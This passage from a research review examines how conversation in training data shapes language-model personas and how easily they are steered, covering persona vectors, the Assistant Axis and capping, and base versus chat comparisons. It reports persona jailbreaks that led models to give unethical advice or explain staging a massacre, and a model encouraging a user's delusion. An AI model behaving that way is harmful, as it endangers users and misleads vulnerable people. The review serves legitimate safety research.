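The uncertainty in the average is smaller than this spread. The main experiment used 20 prompts with ten answers each. If the format test used the same numbers, and the 200 answers were independent, the average would be uncertain by only about 2 points. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the gap between dialogue and narration in Olmo 3 is still probably real for these prompts.

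The smaller differences between vectors are less reliable. The narration vector did better than the dialogue vector in dialogue when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, but when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the dialogue vector produced an average evil score of 47.8 and the narration vector 33.9. The vectors also made the text less coherent by different amounts, so comparing their effects on the evil score is not completely fair. The judge rated coherence at an average of 56 out of 100 with the description vector and about 71 with either of the others.

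Such variation is common in activation steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of writing the prompts used to extract steering vectors. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples. None was clearly best, even though the vectors often pointed in different directions. Steering worked better when the difference between contrasting examples had a consistent direction from pair to pair. A vector is an average of those differences, so it fits some samples well and others badly.

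*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B. Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others, and these were largely the same in both models. This suggests that steerability depends more on the trait than on the model, which would limit how much the share of dialogue in pretraining data could matter. But one model could still be easier to steer on every trait, even if the order of the traits is the same in both. Both models were also trained mostly on ordinary mixed text, so they are a poor test of how an unusually dialogue-heavy corpus would affect steerability.

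### Finding the Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is an attempt to measure a model's whole persona rather than a single trait such as malice or humor. To find it, Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including gamers, oracles and hives, and asked the model the same 240 questions in every role. A judge checked whether the model was playing the role in each answer. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers that passed to get a vector for each role.

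In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, 70% of the variation among roles came from just 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model. The most important dimension ran from consultants, reviewers and analysts at one end to bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The models' normal answers fell very close to the consultants' end. The roles' positions along this dimension were very similar in all three models.

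Lu and colleagues calculated the Assistant Axis like a persona vector, but with all the other characters in place of the opposite trait. They did not use the main dimension as the axis because in another model it might not separate the assistant from other roles.

### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues looked for the same dimensions in the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found them almost unchanged. Each role's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the corresponding vector in the chat model. However, the base model was processing answers that the chat model had written. The two models evidently represent these answers in nearly the same way, but this doesn't show that the base model would have produced them.

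In a more informative test, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding the axes from the chat models. They gave the base models openings that did not mention an AI, such as "My job is to", and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. With steering towards the assistant end, the imagined speakers were more often therapists and consultants and less often people with a religious purpose. They also more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful.

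The assistant seems to draw partly on helpful people the model learned about in pretraining, such as therapists and consultants. Their work involves a lot of talking, but a model could learn about them without reading any conversations, because company profiles, job adverts and articles presumably describe them in detail. Training a model without transcripts and extracting the axis again would show whether conversation contributes anything that other text doesn't, but neither base model allows that comparison.

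### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues sorted the users' messages by where the model's next reply fell on the axis. Replies stayed near the assistant end when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical advice. They moved away from it when users disclosed painful feelings, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed the model to describe its own experience, as in one message that asked what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out".

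Because each reply depends so much on the latest message, a model can also return to its assistant persona after leaving it. In one conversation, Qwen agreed to play a broker who arranged insider trading and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary questions about how things work, it was again close to the assistant persona, and it refused about half the time when the user asked for help getting a fake passport.

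Models are more likely to give harmful answers when they move away from the assistant persona, but the risk also depends on which character they adopt. Lu and colleagues asked models to play a role, then asked a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon was much more willing to help with the harmful request.

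Coding conversations may also be less stable than these fairly short ones suggested. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in long AI coding sessions, and some drifted substantially. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's usual manner, while compressing the earlier part of the session did not reliably do so. A small amount of the right dialogue in the context can evidently stabilise a persona, but the same text might not have a lasting effect in pretraining.

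### Keeping activations near the assistant

The limit that Lu and colleagues placed on movement along the axis is called activation capping. Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, while capping changes only those that have moved too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along that axis. The lowest position allowed is τ. If τ is 20 and the activation is at 12, the formula moves it up by 8. If the activation is already at 25, the formula leaves it unchanged.

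The researchers set τ so that a quarter of the activations in their original set of answers, which included the other roles, fell below it. This threshold was close to the average for normal assistant answers. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80. These settings reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%.

Capping also helped in conversations without a jailbreak. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model was more measured and did not encourage the delusion. Lu and colleagues gave both versions the same user messages, so the user could not react to the capped model's better answers. A real conversation might have gone differently after the first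 few turns.

These results don't show whether different pretraining data would have made capping less necessary. A model with more dialogue in pretraining might drift less, or might drift further and need a tighter limit.

### Characters in a chat and characters in a story

A language model appears to work differently internally when it plays a character in a chat than when it writes about one. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 3 4B's activations when it answered as itself, when it played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and when it wrote a story. The comparison used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing.

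At a middle layer, the normal assistant shared 44 of the selected features with the characters it played but only 7 with the stories. Amplifying a few features made the model behave more like an assistant, and in the later layers these features were active during role-play but not during stories. So when the model plays a dog in a chat, it still partly represents an assistant pretending to be a dog, which it does not do when it writes a story about a dog.

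If so, learning about characters from fiction and learning to play them in conversation may affect the assistant differently, even though "evil" vectors from stories and dialogue both worked in base models. But Danilov and colleagues studied only chat models, so post-training may have created the difference. The story prompts also involved a different task, which could explain part of the difference.

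The study also found features that distinguish a detached assistant from a model absorbed in a character or story. When a user expressed strong emotion, these features sometimes became active and the model's replies turned theatrical, even though nobody had asked for role-play. Gemma switched into this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns. The study did not trace this difference to the models' training data.

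### Languages with more and less text

Comparing languages within one model is a rough substitute for changing the corpus, because the model learns from far more text in some languages than in others. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the Assistant Axis from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. They used each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, as a proxy for its share of the training text, which Qwen's developers have not published.

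The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.97, and two in Swahili had 0.89, so noise explains only a small part of the range. Languages with more web text generally had axes closer to the English one. They also had a wider gap between the assistant and the other roles (rank correlation 0.90).

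In languages with little text, the model's normal answers were closer to the role-playing end of the English axis. Yoo and colleagues suggest that it might take less to move the model out of its assistant persona in these languages, which would fit earlier evidence that jailbreaks work better in them. But when they asked the model to play harmless characters, it fully adopted the role in 82% of answers in languages with plenty of text and in only 38% in those with the least. More text may have made the model better both at recognising and playing characters and at keeping the assistant distinct from them.

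Poor language skills could produce the same result. A model that struggles with Javanese may fail to play a pirate in it, just as it fails at other tasks in the language. The researchers also relied on machine translations that no native speaker had checked, and on a judge that may be less accurate in some languages.

Chinese was an exception. The similarity of its axis to the English one was only 0.62, even though Chinese has one of the largest shares of Common Crawl and Qwen's developer is Chinese. The gap between the assistant and the other roles was also wider in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues think that training on politically sensitive topics may have given the Chinese assistant an extra element of rule-following. If they are right, the content of the training mattered more for Chinese than the amount of text.

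These comparisons also can't separate pretraining from post-training, since a language with many web pages probably has more example conversations for post-training too. They don't isolate dialogue either, because a language with more forum threads usually has more news, books and company websites. Yoo and colleagues conclude that finding the cause would require access to the training data or controlled experiments that vary it. An experiment on dialogue would have to vary its share of the pretraining data while holding the language, the total amount of text and the post-training fixed, then extract the axis from each model using the same prompts.

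## Base models compared with their chat versions

Developers often publish a base model along with the chat model they made from it, so researchers can compare the two without training anything. Post-training includes many example conversations, so the comparison is relevant to the effect of dialogue, though it may not isolate it. If training on conversations makes a persona easier to change, chat models should take on new personas more readily than base models.

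The evidence on whether base models or their chat versions are better at adopting a persona appears to conflict. Base models are better at continuing a conversation as one of its participants, but chat models seem to be better at acting out a personality from a description.

### Writing a person's next message

Kang and colleagues gave models the start of a real conversation and had them write what one of the people might say next. The conversations came from Reddit threads, two collections of chatbot logs (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), dialogues about finding restaurants and sights in Cambridge (MultiWOZ), and dialogues between two people planning a trip (DialOp). The researchers name seven pairs of base and chat models and give results for six, which have 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight continuations of each conversation.

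The base models received only the transcript, which ended with the name of the next speaker. The chat models also received an instruction to continue as that speaker. The results therefore reflect this difference in prompts as well as the effect of post-training.

One of the measures is perplexity, or how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

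In the Reddit data, the base version of Qwen2.5 14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on what people wrote, and the chat version had 32.2. On its own text, the chat version's perplexity was 2.8, compared with 16.5 for the base version. The chat version assigned high probability to replies that usually differed from what people wrote.

Kang and colleagues argue that a good simulator of people should have about the same perplexity on human text as on its own. They describe the base models as close to this, which slightly overstates the result, since on WildChat the base models' perplexity was 1.4 to 2.5 times as high on their own text as on the users' messages.

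Perplexity scores one message at a time. To compare whole collections of messages, the researchers used MAUVE, which groups messages with similar meanings and compares how often people and the model write messages from each group. A score of 1 means the two collections are indistinguishable. The score falls if the model writes things people rarely write or misses things they do write, so a model that always gave the most typical reply would score badly.

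They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different meanings appear among a model's eight continuations of the same conversation. The score is 1 if all eight mean the same thing and 8 if they have nothing in common. The table gives averages over the six pairs, calculated from the figures for each model.

| Conversations | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, chat | Vendi, base | Vendi, chat |
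|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96 | 0.72 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| WildChat | 0.95 | 0.68 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.93 | 0.72 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.68 | 0.60 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| DialOp | 0.55 | 0.28 | 6.4 | 3.4 |

The base models wrote more like people and with more variety in all five sets. The chat models may have lost more variety than their Vendi scores indicate, because the researchers removed exact duplicates before calculating the scores.

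Some results differed from the averages. On MultiWOZ, both Qwen2.5 chat models had slightly higher MAUVE scores than their base versions (0.75 against 0.71 for the larger model). They also gave information, made requests and said thank you at rates closer to those of people. In these dialogues, each person works through a written list of goals, which may suit a model that has learned to follow instructions.

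The chat models also differed far more from each other than the base models did. On Reddit, every base model scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE, while the chat models ranged from 0.41 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.90 for Mistral's 24B model. So post-training can leave this ability almost intact or remove much of it, depending on how the developer does it. The pretraining corpora presumably differed too, but the base models scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have detected any effect of those differences.

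### Training a model to be the user

Another way to compare base and chat models is to train both to play a new role. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to write the user's side of chatbot conversations, instead of the assistant's side that chat models normally learn. They used 343,951 conversations from WildChat and gave the model a short summary of what each user wanted, such as travel recommendations for Algeria. They started some models from the base version and others from the chat version.

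The table shows how the two 8-billion-parameter models turned out.

| Test | Started from base | Started from chat | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 80.2% | 56.5% | 90.2% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score) | 63.5 | 57.0 | |
| Staying in the user's role | 94.0% | 95.5% | |
| Sticking to the original request | 94.7% | 97.8% | |

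The model that started as an assistant stayed in its new role at least as well as the one that started from the base version. It mostly kept the style of its earlier training, since its messages still looked machine-written much more often. Its perplexity on real users' messages from another dataset was also higher, at 27.3, compared with 7.4 for the other model with the summary and 14.9 without it.

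This suggests that fine-tuning can replace the assistant's role fairly completely while leaving traces of its manner. It does not show how easily the role can be replaced, because a third of a million conversations is a lot of training and the researchers did not report when each model changed.

Prompting an ordinary chat model to act as a user was much less reliable than training a model to do so. Naous and colleagues tested whether models playing the user would slip into the assistant's role. In the test, the user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. If the model playing the user supplied an answer, the researchers counted this as a slip. GPT-4o slipped 61% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o mini 20%, while the models trained as users slipped 2% to 9% of the time. The rates for chat models may exaggerate the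 problem, because a real person might also guess and there is no human score to compare with.

One of their results seems to contradict the Reddit and WildChat comparisons. Before any training on users' messages, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 98.3 on WildChat users' messages, and the chat version had 26.2. Kang and colleagues, also using WildChat, reported 4.3 for the base version of the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B and 5.3 for the chat version.

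Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of messages. Naous and colleagues included the message that opens each conversation, which is the hardest to predict because nothing comes before it, while Kang and colleagues left it out. Naous and colleagues also don't say how they formatted the base model's input. If they used the special markers that separate turns in a chat model's input, the base model may have learned little about what those markers mean. A base model can be very good at continuing as a particular speaker, but only if the prompt resembles its training data.

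### Answering as described

The evidence in favour of chat models starts with personality questionnaires. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave one to Google's base model PaLM and to Flan-PaLM, the same model after further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Both models are now several generations old.

They used Cronbach's alpha to check whether each model's answers were consistent. Alpha is close to 1 when the answers to different questions about a trait rise and fall together, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It can be negative if the answers tend to move in opposite directions.

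| Trait | PaLM 62B (base) | Flan-PaLM 8B | Flan-PaLM 62B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Agreeableness | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.55 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Openness | −0.35 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Serapio-García and colleagues found that even a small instruction-trained model gave far more consistent answers than a base model nearly eight times its size. They attribute this reliability more to instruction training than to size.

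The base model may have learned about personality even though its answers were erratic. When little in the prompt establishes who is speaking, a model may in effect answer one question as a tidy person and the next as a careless one, as the early Twitter chatbot did. Consistent answers also don't show that a model will follow instructions to change its persona, since it could fill in a questionnaire very consistently and still not act more extraverted when asked.

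*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) tested requests of this kind on four chat models. It shows how well these models follow descriptions, but not whether they do so better than base models, because it tested no base models.

One experiment tested ways to make Llama 3.1 8B express emotions such as anger or joy, with GPT-4o judging which emotion its open-ended answers expressed. Naming the emotion in the prompt produced the intended emotion in 74.6% of cases. Adding five example statements raised this to 84.6%, and also using stronger wording raised it to 87.3%. Adding a vector to the activations in two middle layers worked about as well as naming the emotion, as did fine-tuning on emotional sentences. Adding vectors at high strength in every layer reached 92.4%, but fluency fell from 5.0 to 2.4 out of 5.

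Prompting also got a perfect score when the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, but this is less impressive because the prompt already contained the answer.

Chat models are not very good at expressing a trait mildly. When the prompt asked for very little of an emotion, Llama still expressed it in about 60% of its answers, compared with 80% when the prompt asked for a very intense emotion. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues used examples to make Llama extraverted, nearly all its answers to a test about everyday situations got the highest possible rating.

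Neuroticism and agreeableness were also hard to change on the everyday situations test, even with strong prompts, perhaps because post-training had made the models so calm and agreeable. Running the same prompts on the base versions would test this directly. A seemingly harmless persona can have side effects too. Making Llama joyful, whether with a prompt or a vector, weakened its resistance to jailbreaks.

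### Implied and described speakers

The conflict mostly disappears if adopting a speaker implied by the context and following a description of one are separate abilities. A base model given half of a Reddit argument has to infer what kind of person is writing and continue in the same style. A chat model given "you are an angry person" has an instruction to follow, which it can do without sounding like anyone in particular.

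In an example from DialOp, one of two people planning a trip had private notes listing about ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. The other person opened by asking how they were. The person with the notes said they were fine, and so did the base model when it played that role. The chat model said it was good, then immediately asked for COVID-friendly recommendations with outdoor seating.

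This was typical. The chat models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, depending on the model, while people averaged 0.9 and base models 0.9 to 1.2. The chat model would score higher on a test of whether the reply reflects the notes, but the base model would score higher if the test were whether it sounds like the person.

Kang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of model by having a base model write several possible messages and a chat model pick one without editing it. With Mistral's base model as the writer and Qwen3 14B as the judge, the MAUVE score on MultiWOZ rose from 0.67 for the base model alone to 0.87. But when Qwen3's own base model was the writer, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.40, so the method is not reliable yet.

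The emotion experiments and many-shot jailbreaks both show that chat models still learn from examples in the prompt, so the two abilities overlap in practice. But more dialogue in pretraining might not improve both. Forum threads imply many speakers but rarely show one person describing a personality and another acting it out. Extra threads could therefore make a model quicker to infer a speaker's personality from a transcript without making its chat version any better at following an instruction to act like a pirate. A steerability benchmark that uses only system prompts would miss that change.

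### A hundred rounds in character

Chat models take on a described persona easily, but they do not keep it very well. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven chat models to play eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

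The researchers cut each conversation at evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions at each point. As the conversations went on, the models answered questions about their characters' lives less accurately, sounded less like the characters and stepped out of character more often. The decline was steeper in the conversations with ordinary requests. Larger models declined less, but even the largest showed some decline.

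As the models lost their assigned characters, their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no character assigned, rather than becoming erratic. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished a model in character from the same model out of character. Even the longest conversations were well within the amount of text the models could process, so exceeding that limit does not explain the change.

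The characters also answered harmful requests more often than the default assistant at first, but by the end they refused about as often. Sometimes the assistant's caution returned too strongly. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first explained how to stage a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds.

This seems consistent with the drift away from the assistant that Lu and colleagues found. Practical questions kept their models close to the assistant, so requests for recipes and travel plans should bring it back.

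The fading is harder to explain with a simple version of speaker inference. Every reply in character is further evidence that the speaker is Gaston, so the persona should be very secure after a hundred of them. Perhaps small lapses count as evidence that the speaker is the assistant, and each one makes the next more likely. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description at the start, which can then no longer outweigh "strong pretrained priors".

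The word "pretrained" goes beyond their evidence, because they tested no base models and the personas faded towards an assistant that post-training had shaped. A base model continuing a very long transcript of Gaston might also lose the character, since Kang and colleagues mention that base models can lose track of a speaker's state over long contexts. But the base model would be less likely to turn into a helpful assistant, so comparing how the base and chat versions lose the character would help to show what post-training contributes.

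A manipulation score taken from the first reply can overstate how far a prompt has changed the model. A user who wants the model to keep playing Gaston may have to keep reminding it.

### Post-training changes several things at once

A chat model has seen more conversation than its base version and is worse at continuing text as an ordinary person. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of dialogue, so they don't show that the additional conversation caused the decline.

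In post-training conversations, unlike forum threads, developers usually train the model to predict only the assistant's replies, so it gets no practice in writing the other speaker. The replies also all come from roughly the same character. Thousands of examples of one polite voice could easily reduce the variety of a model's writing, and might do so even if the examples were essays instead of conversations.

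Instruction following is another possible cause. Flan-PaLM answered questionnaires much more consistently after training on tasks, many of which were not conversations, so a model may not need extra dialogue for this. Preference training could also narrow the range of personas. In Olmo 3, the vectors for evil and sycophancy weakened mainly during this stage.

Recent base models are also an imperfect baseline, because their midtraining may already have included a good deal of text that resembles an assistant's replies.

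The amount of data involved also makes the share of dialogue an unlikely explanation. Naous and colleagues trained their user models on about a million samples of at most 2,048 tokens each, or no more than 2.1 billion tokens. Adding that to a pretraining corpus of several trillion tokens would raise the dialogue share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Yet it was enough to make an assistant model imitate a user passably. The content of the conversations and their place at the end of training evidently mattered much more than their share of the total training text.

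### Separating the causes

A better comparison would start several versions from the same base model and give each one the same amount of further training.

| Version | Further training |
|---|---|
| Many speakers | Conversations between many different people, in which the model learns every turn |
| One assistant | The same conversations, with one side rewritten in a single consistent voice |
| Instructions | The same content as tasks and answers, with no speakers |
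| Preferences | The one-assistant conversations, then preference training |

Researchers would then test the original base model and every other version on writing the next message in a transcript and on adopting a personality described in the prompt. All the models would need the same prompts, in a plain format that the base model can handle. A third test would measure how long each persona lasts.

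If conversation itself makes models more flexible, the many-speakers version should pick up an implied speaker faster than the base model does. If models lose variety because of the single voice, the one-assistant version should lose variety but the many-speakers version should not. If the version trained on instructions follows descriptions as well as the one-assistant version, conversation probably contributes little to that ability.

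Part of this would take few resources, because Naous and colleagues have released their 8-billion-parameter user model. Another team could train the same base model on the assistant's half of the same WildChat conversations. Both models would then have read the same dialogue, but each would have learned to predict a different side of it. The users were many people from 192 countries, while ChatGPT wrote all the replies, so the experiment would compare learning from many writers with learning from one. Training the user model took 227 hours on four graphics processors, which is within reach of a university group. The assistant's replies are longer than the users' messages, so the team would have to match the number of tokens that each model learns to predict.

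These results might not carry over to pretraining, however. The timing of the reflections that Minder and colleagues added mattered, so a hundred billion tokens of forum threads at the start of training could affect a persona differently from two billion tokens of chat at the end.

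## Released models trained on unusually much or little conversation

A few research teams have pretrained models on far more or far less conversation than usual, for purposes such as building a better chatbot or simulating the past. Some of them also tested how well the model could play a part. Most of these models are poor natural experiments on the effect of dialogue, because they tend to be unusual in size, design or fine-tuning too, and few teams trained a second model that differed only in its data.

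### A chatbot raised on forums

Google's LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter chatbot model, was trained on an unusually large amount of conversation. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report that dialogue from public forums made up 50% of the pretraining data, but they don't say whether they counted documents, words or tokens. They list 1.12 billion dialogues alongside 2.97 billion documents, so dialogues would make up only 27% of the items. If dialogue supplied half of the 1.56 trillion words, the average utterance would be about 58 words long, which is plausible for a forum post. The 50% therefore probably refers to words or tokens.

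PaLM, another Google model from 2022, reportedly had a similar share of social media conversation in its training data. Its base version gave erratic answers to personality questionnaires. If that figure is right, training on a lot of conversation was not enough to give the model a stable personality.

Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA in two roles. In one, it played Mount Everest and taught people about itself, prompted only with an opening line introducing itself as the mountain. In the other, it recommended music, prompted with a few sample turns of conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with the finished model and with a version that had only been pretrained. Other crowdworkers judged whether each reply suited the role and whether it was helpful.

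| Role | Version | Replies in role | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | Pretrained only | 85% | 18% |
| Mount Everest | Fine-tuned | 91% | 65% |
| Music recommender | Pretrained only | 84% | 31% |
| Music recommender | Fine-tuned | 89% | 57% |

One sentence was enough to make a model with no post-training speak as a mountain most of the time. Fine-tuning made the replies much more helpful but hardly changed how often they suited the role. The four versions shared 600 turns of conversation, so the differences of 5 and 6 points could easily be due to chance.

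The high scores fit the idea that training on dialogue teaches a model to take on a speaker's persona from few cues. But Google did not give the same test to a model trained on ordinary web text, which might have done just as well. Nobody tried to make LaMDA drop its mountain persona either, so the test shows how easily it took on a persona but gives very little evidence of how firmly it held one.

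While playing Mount Everest, LaMDA sometimes referred to Everest in the third person. Thoppilan and colleagues think it was reverting to its training data, which mostly contained people acting as people. If so, training on forum dialogue might make a model quick to imitate the kinds of people who post in forums, but less reliable in other roles.

### Mistaking itself for the other speaker

A high dialogue share did not stop an earlier chatbot from confusing the two sides of a conversation. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied a 2.7-billion-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot, which had been trained on 1.5 billion examples of dialogue. They fine-tuned it on conversations from a fantasy game in which each player has a character. In one test conversation, the model played a kitchen helper. When the other character, a hunter, named a price for some meat,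 the model replied that it was "just a poor hunter trying to make a living".

Crowdworkers talked to the model in 100 conversations and marked each reply in which it took on the wrong identity. This happened in 6.45% of the model's replies, and at least once in 35.1% of conversations. The human rates were 1.34% and 5%.

The model could read only the last 128 tokens, so it might have made these mistakes because its character's description was no longer included. Shuster and colleagues extended the limit to 1,024 tokens, enough for every conversation in the dataset, but the mistakes became slightly more common (7.35% of replies).

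They next trained the model to name the character who was speaking as well as to write replies. It learned to pick the right character out of 427 about 87% of the time, but it made more identity mistakes than before, in 10% of replies and 49% of conversations. So a model can be good at identifying speakers and still fail to stay one character, which counts against the hope that practice in telling speakers apart will automatically make a persona harder to dislodge.

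Changing the network to refer back to the character descriptions as it generated text did lower the rate, to 4% of replies. Combining a similar change with a filter that rejected out-of-character replies lowered it to 2.23%. The pretraining data stayed the same throughout, which shows how much a model's design can affect its ability to maintain a persona.

Shuster and colleagues did not compare BlenderBot with a model pretrained on other text, so the confusion may be unrelated to dialogue. BlenderBot is also small by current standards.

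### Telling the model who is speaking

Forum posts rarely come with a description of their author. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added such descriptions and measured the effect in *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering*, which makes theirs the best-controlled of these experiments.

The researchers started with 5.6 billion Reddit comments. They used a small language model to turn personal remarks into short facts about the writer, such as that the writer likes apples, and merged the facts about each person in a conversation into a profile. The resulting dataset has 12 billion tokens. They pretrained one model to predict each reply from the profile and the conversation, and another to predict it from the conversation alone.

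If every fact in a profile came from the reply itself, the model would learn to mention its profile constantly. The researchers therefore mixed in unrelated facts from other people, so that the model had to learn to pick out the relevant ones.

They tested the models on the crowdworker profiles that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2018. A classifier checked each reply against each profile statement, adding a point if the reply supported the statement and subtracting one if the reply contradicted it. Human raters also scored each reply from −1 (contradicts the profile) to 1 (relevant and consistent).

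| Pretraining | Fine-tuned on test-style profiles | Consistency score | Human rating | Replies that contradict the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | No | 10.7 | 0.02 | 5.3% |
| Dialogue with profiles | No | 49.5 | 0.42 | 5.8% |
| Dialogue only | Yes | 18.1 | 0.04 | 5.0% |
| Dialogue with profiles | Yes | 44.3 | 0.44 | 4.1% |

The profiles made a large difference to the consistency score, but the last column shows that this was mostly because the model mentioned its profile much more often. Its rate of contradictions barely changed before fine-tuning and improved only slightly after it. For a character who liked wine, the model without profiles replied that it didn't drink, while the model with profiles agreed enthusiastically about dry wine, in slightly odd English.

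The comparison before fine-tuning is a little unfair, since the dialogue-only model had never been trained on profiles and may not have been able to use one. But the gap remained wide after fine-tuning, when both models had been trained on them. The classifier may also favour the profile-trained model, because it was trained on the same dataset as the tool that extracted the profiles. Human raters saw the same pattern, though, so classifier bias can't fully explain the gap.

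Both models were trained on Reddit conversation, so the dialogue share was the same. Only one model's training text stated who was speaking, and this made that model far more responsive to a persona supplied from outside. The test does not show whether the model would keep to its profile if a user disputed it.

Hong and colleagues also tested Microsoft's DialoGPT, which began as GPT-2, a model trained on web pages, and was then trained on Reddit. After the same fine-tuning, it scored 30.2 for consistency, against 18.1 for the model trained only on Reddit conversation, perhaps because the web pages helped it understand descriptions of people. But this is weak evidence about the effect of dialogue share, because the two models have different designs and DialoGPT contradicted its profile more often (7.0% of replies against 5.0%).

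### A model that stopped reading in 1930

At the other extreme, some models were trained on no forum text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and the same amount of computation, on the web corpus FineWeb.

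*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on questions about the century up to 1930. In 115 of the 866 questions, a model gets a description of a character from an old novel or story and must supply a line the character might speak. The published scores combine these questions with 158 that require other kinds of period writing.

One version of the test measured whether a model gave the real answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. Talkie's base model, which had no forum dialogue in its training data, succeeded on 24.9% of the combined questions and its twin on 13.6%. This gap is weak evidence that leaving out forum dialogue helped. Most questions came with three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score roughly 12% to 25%, and Talkie did at most modestly better. Many of the wrong answers were also in modern English, to which a web-trained model gives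 a higher probability. A modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rose from 9.5% to 14.9% after fine-tuning on period text, which also suggests that familiarity with old prose raises scores.

When the models had to write their own answers, Talkie's base version scored 12.6 and its chat version 32.9, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. GPT-4o scored 26.0. Underwood and colleagues estimate that human readers reliably prefer the higher-scoring model only when the gap is at least 11 points, so Talkie's chat version and GPT-4o were about level. GPT-6 Astra reached 71.4, although its dialogue still tended towards caricature, with too many thees and thous. The researchers give no score for the modern twin on this version of the test.

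Talkie's chat version has another problem as a test of low-dialogue training, because some of its skill at playing characters may come from Claude, a modern chatbot. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, but then used Claude to grade its answers and trained it on conversations between Claude and Talkie.

The twins also differ in much more than dialogue. Talkie's text is full of scanning errors. In a separate experiment, training on text with such errors was only 30% as efficient as training on clean transcriptions, or 70% after simple corrections. Old novels also contain plenty of conversation, so if Talkie can write a line for a character, it may have learned this from fictional dialogue. That would fit the idea that stories can replace forum threads.

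Other researchers could still use the two models for an experiment. Both base models are public, and talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*, offers the second for controlled comparisons. Researchers could extract a persona vector from each model and compare how far each vector shifts its own model. A large difference would not prove that dialogue was the cause, but a very small one would suggest that a model's persona can be steered about as easily without forum text.

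Synthetic textbooks also contain little everyday conversation, and Microsoft's Phi models are known for relying on them. One of these, Phi-4-mini, is the model in which Bigelow and colleagues found that activation steering had no clear effect. This would be expected if textbooks gave a model few distinct personality traits to steer. However, Phi-4-mini is a single small chat model, and there is no otherwise identical model trained on ordinary text to compare it with.

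### Learning only from parents and toddlers

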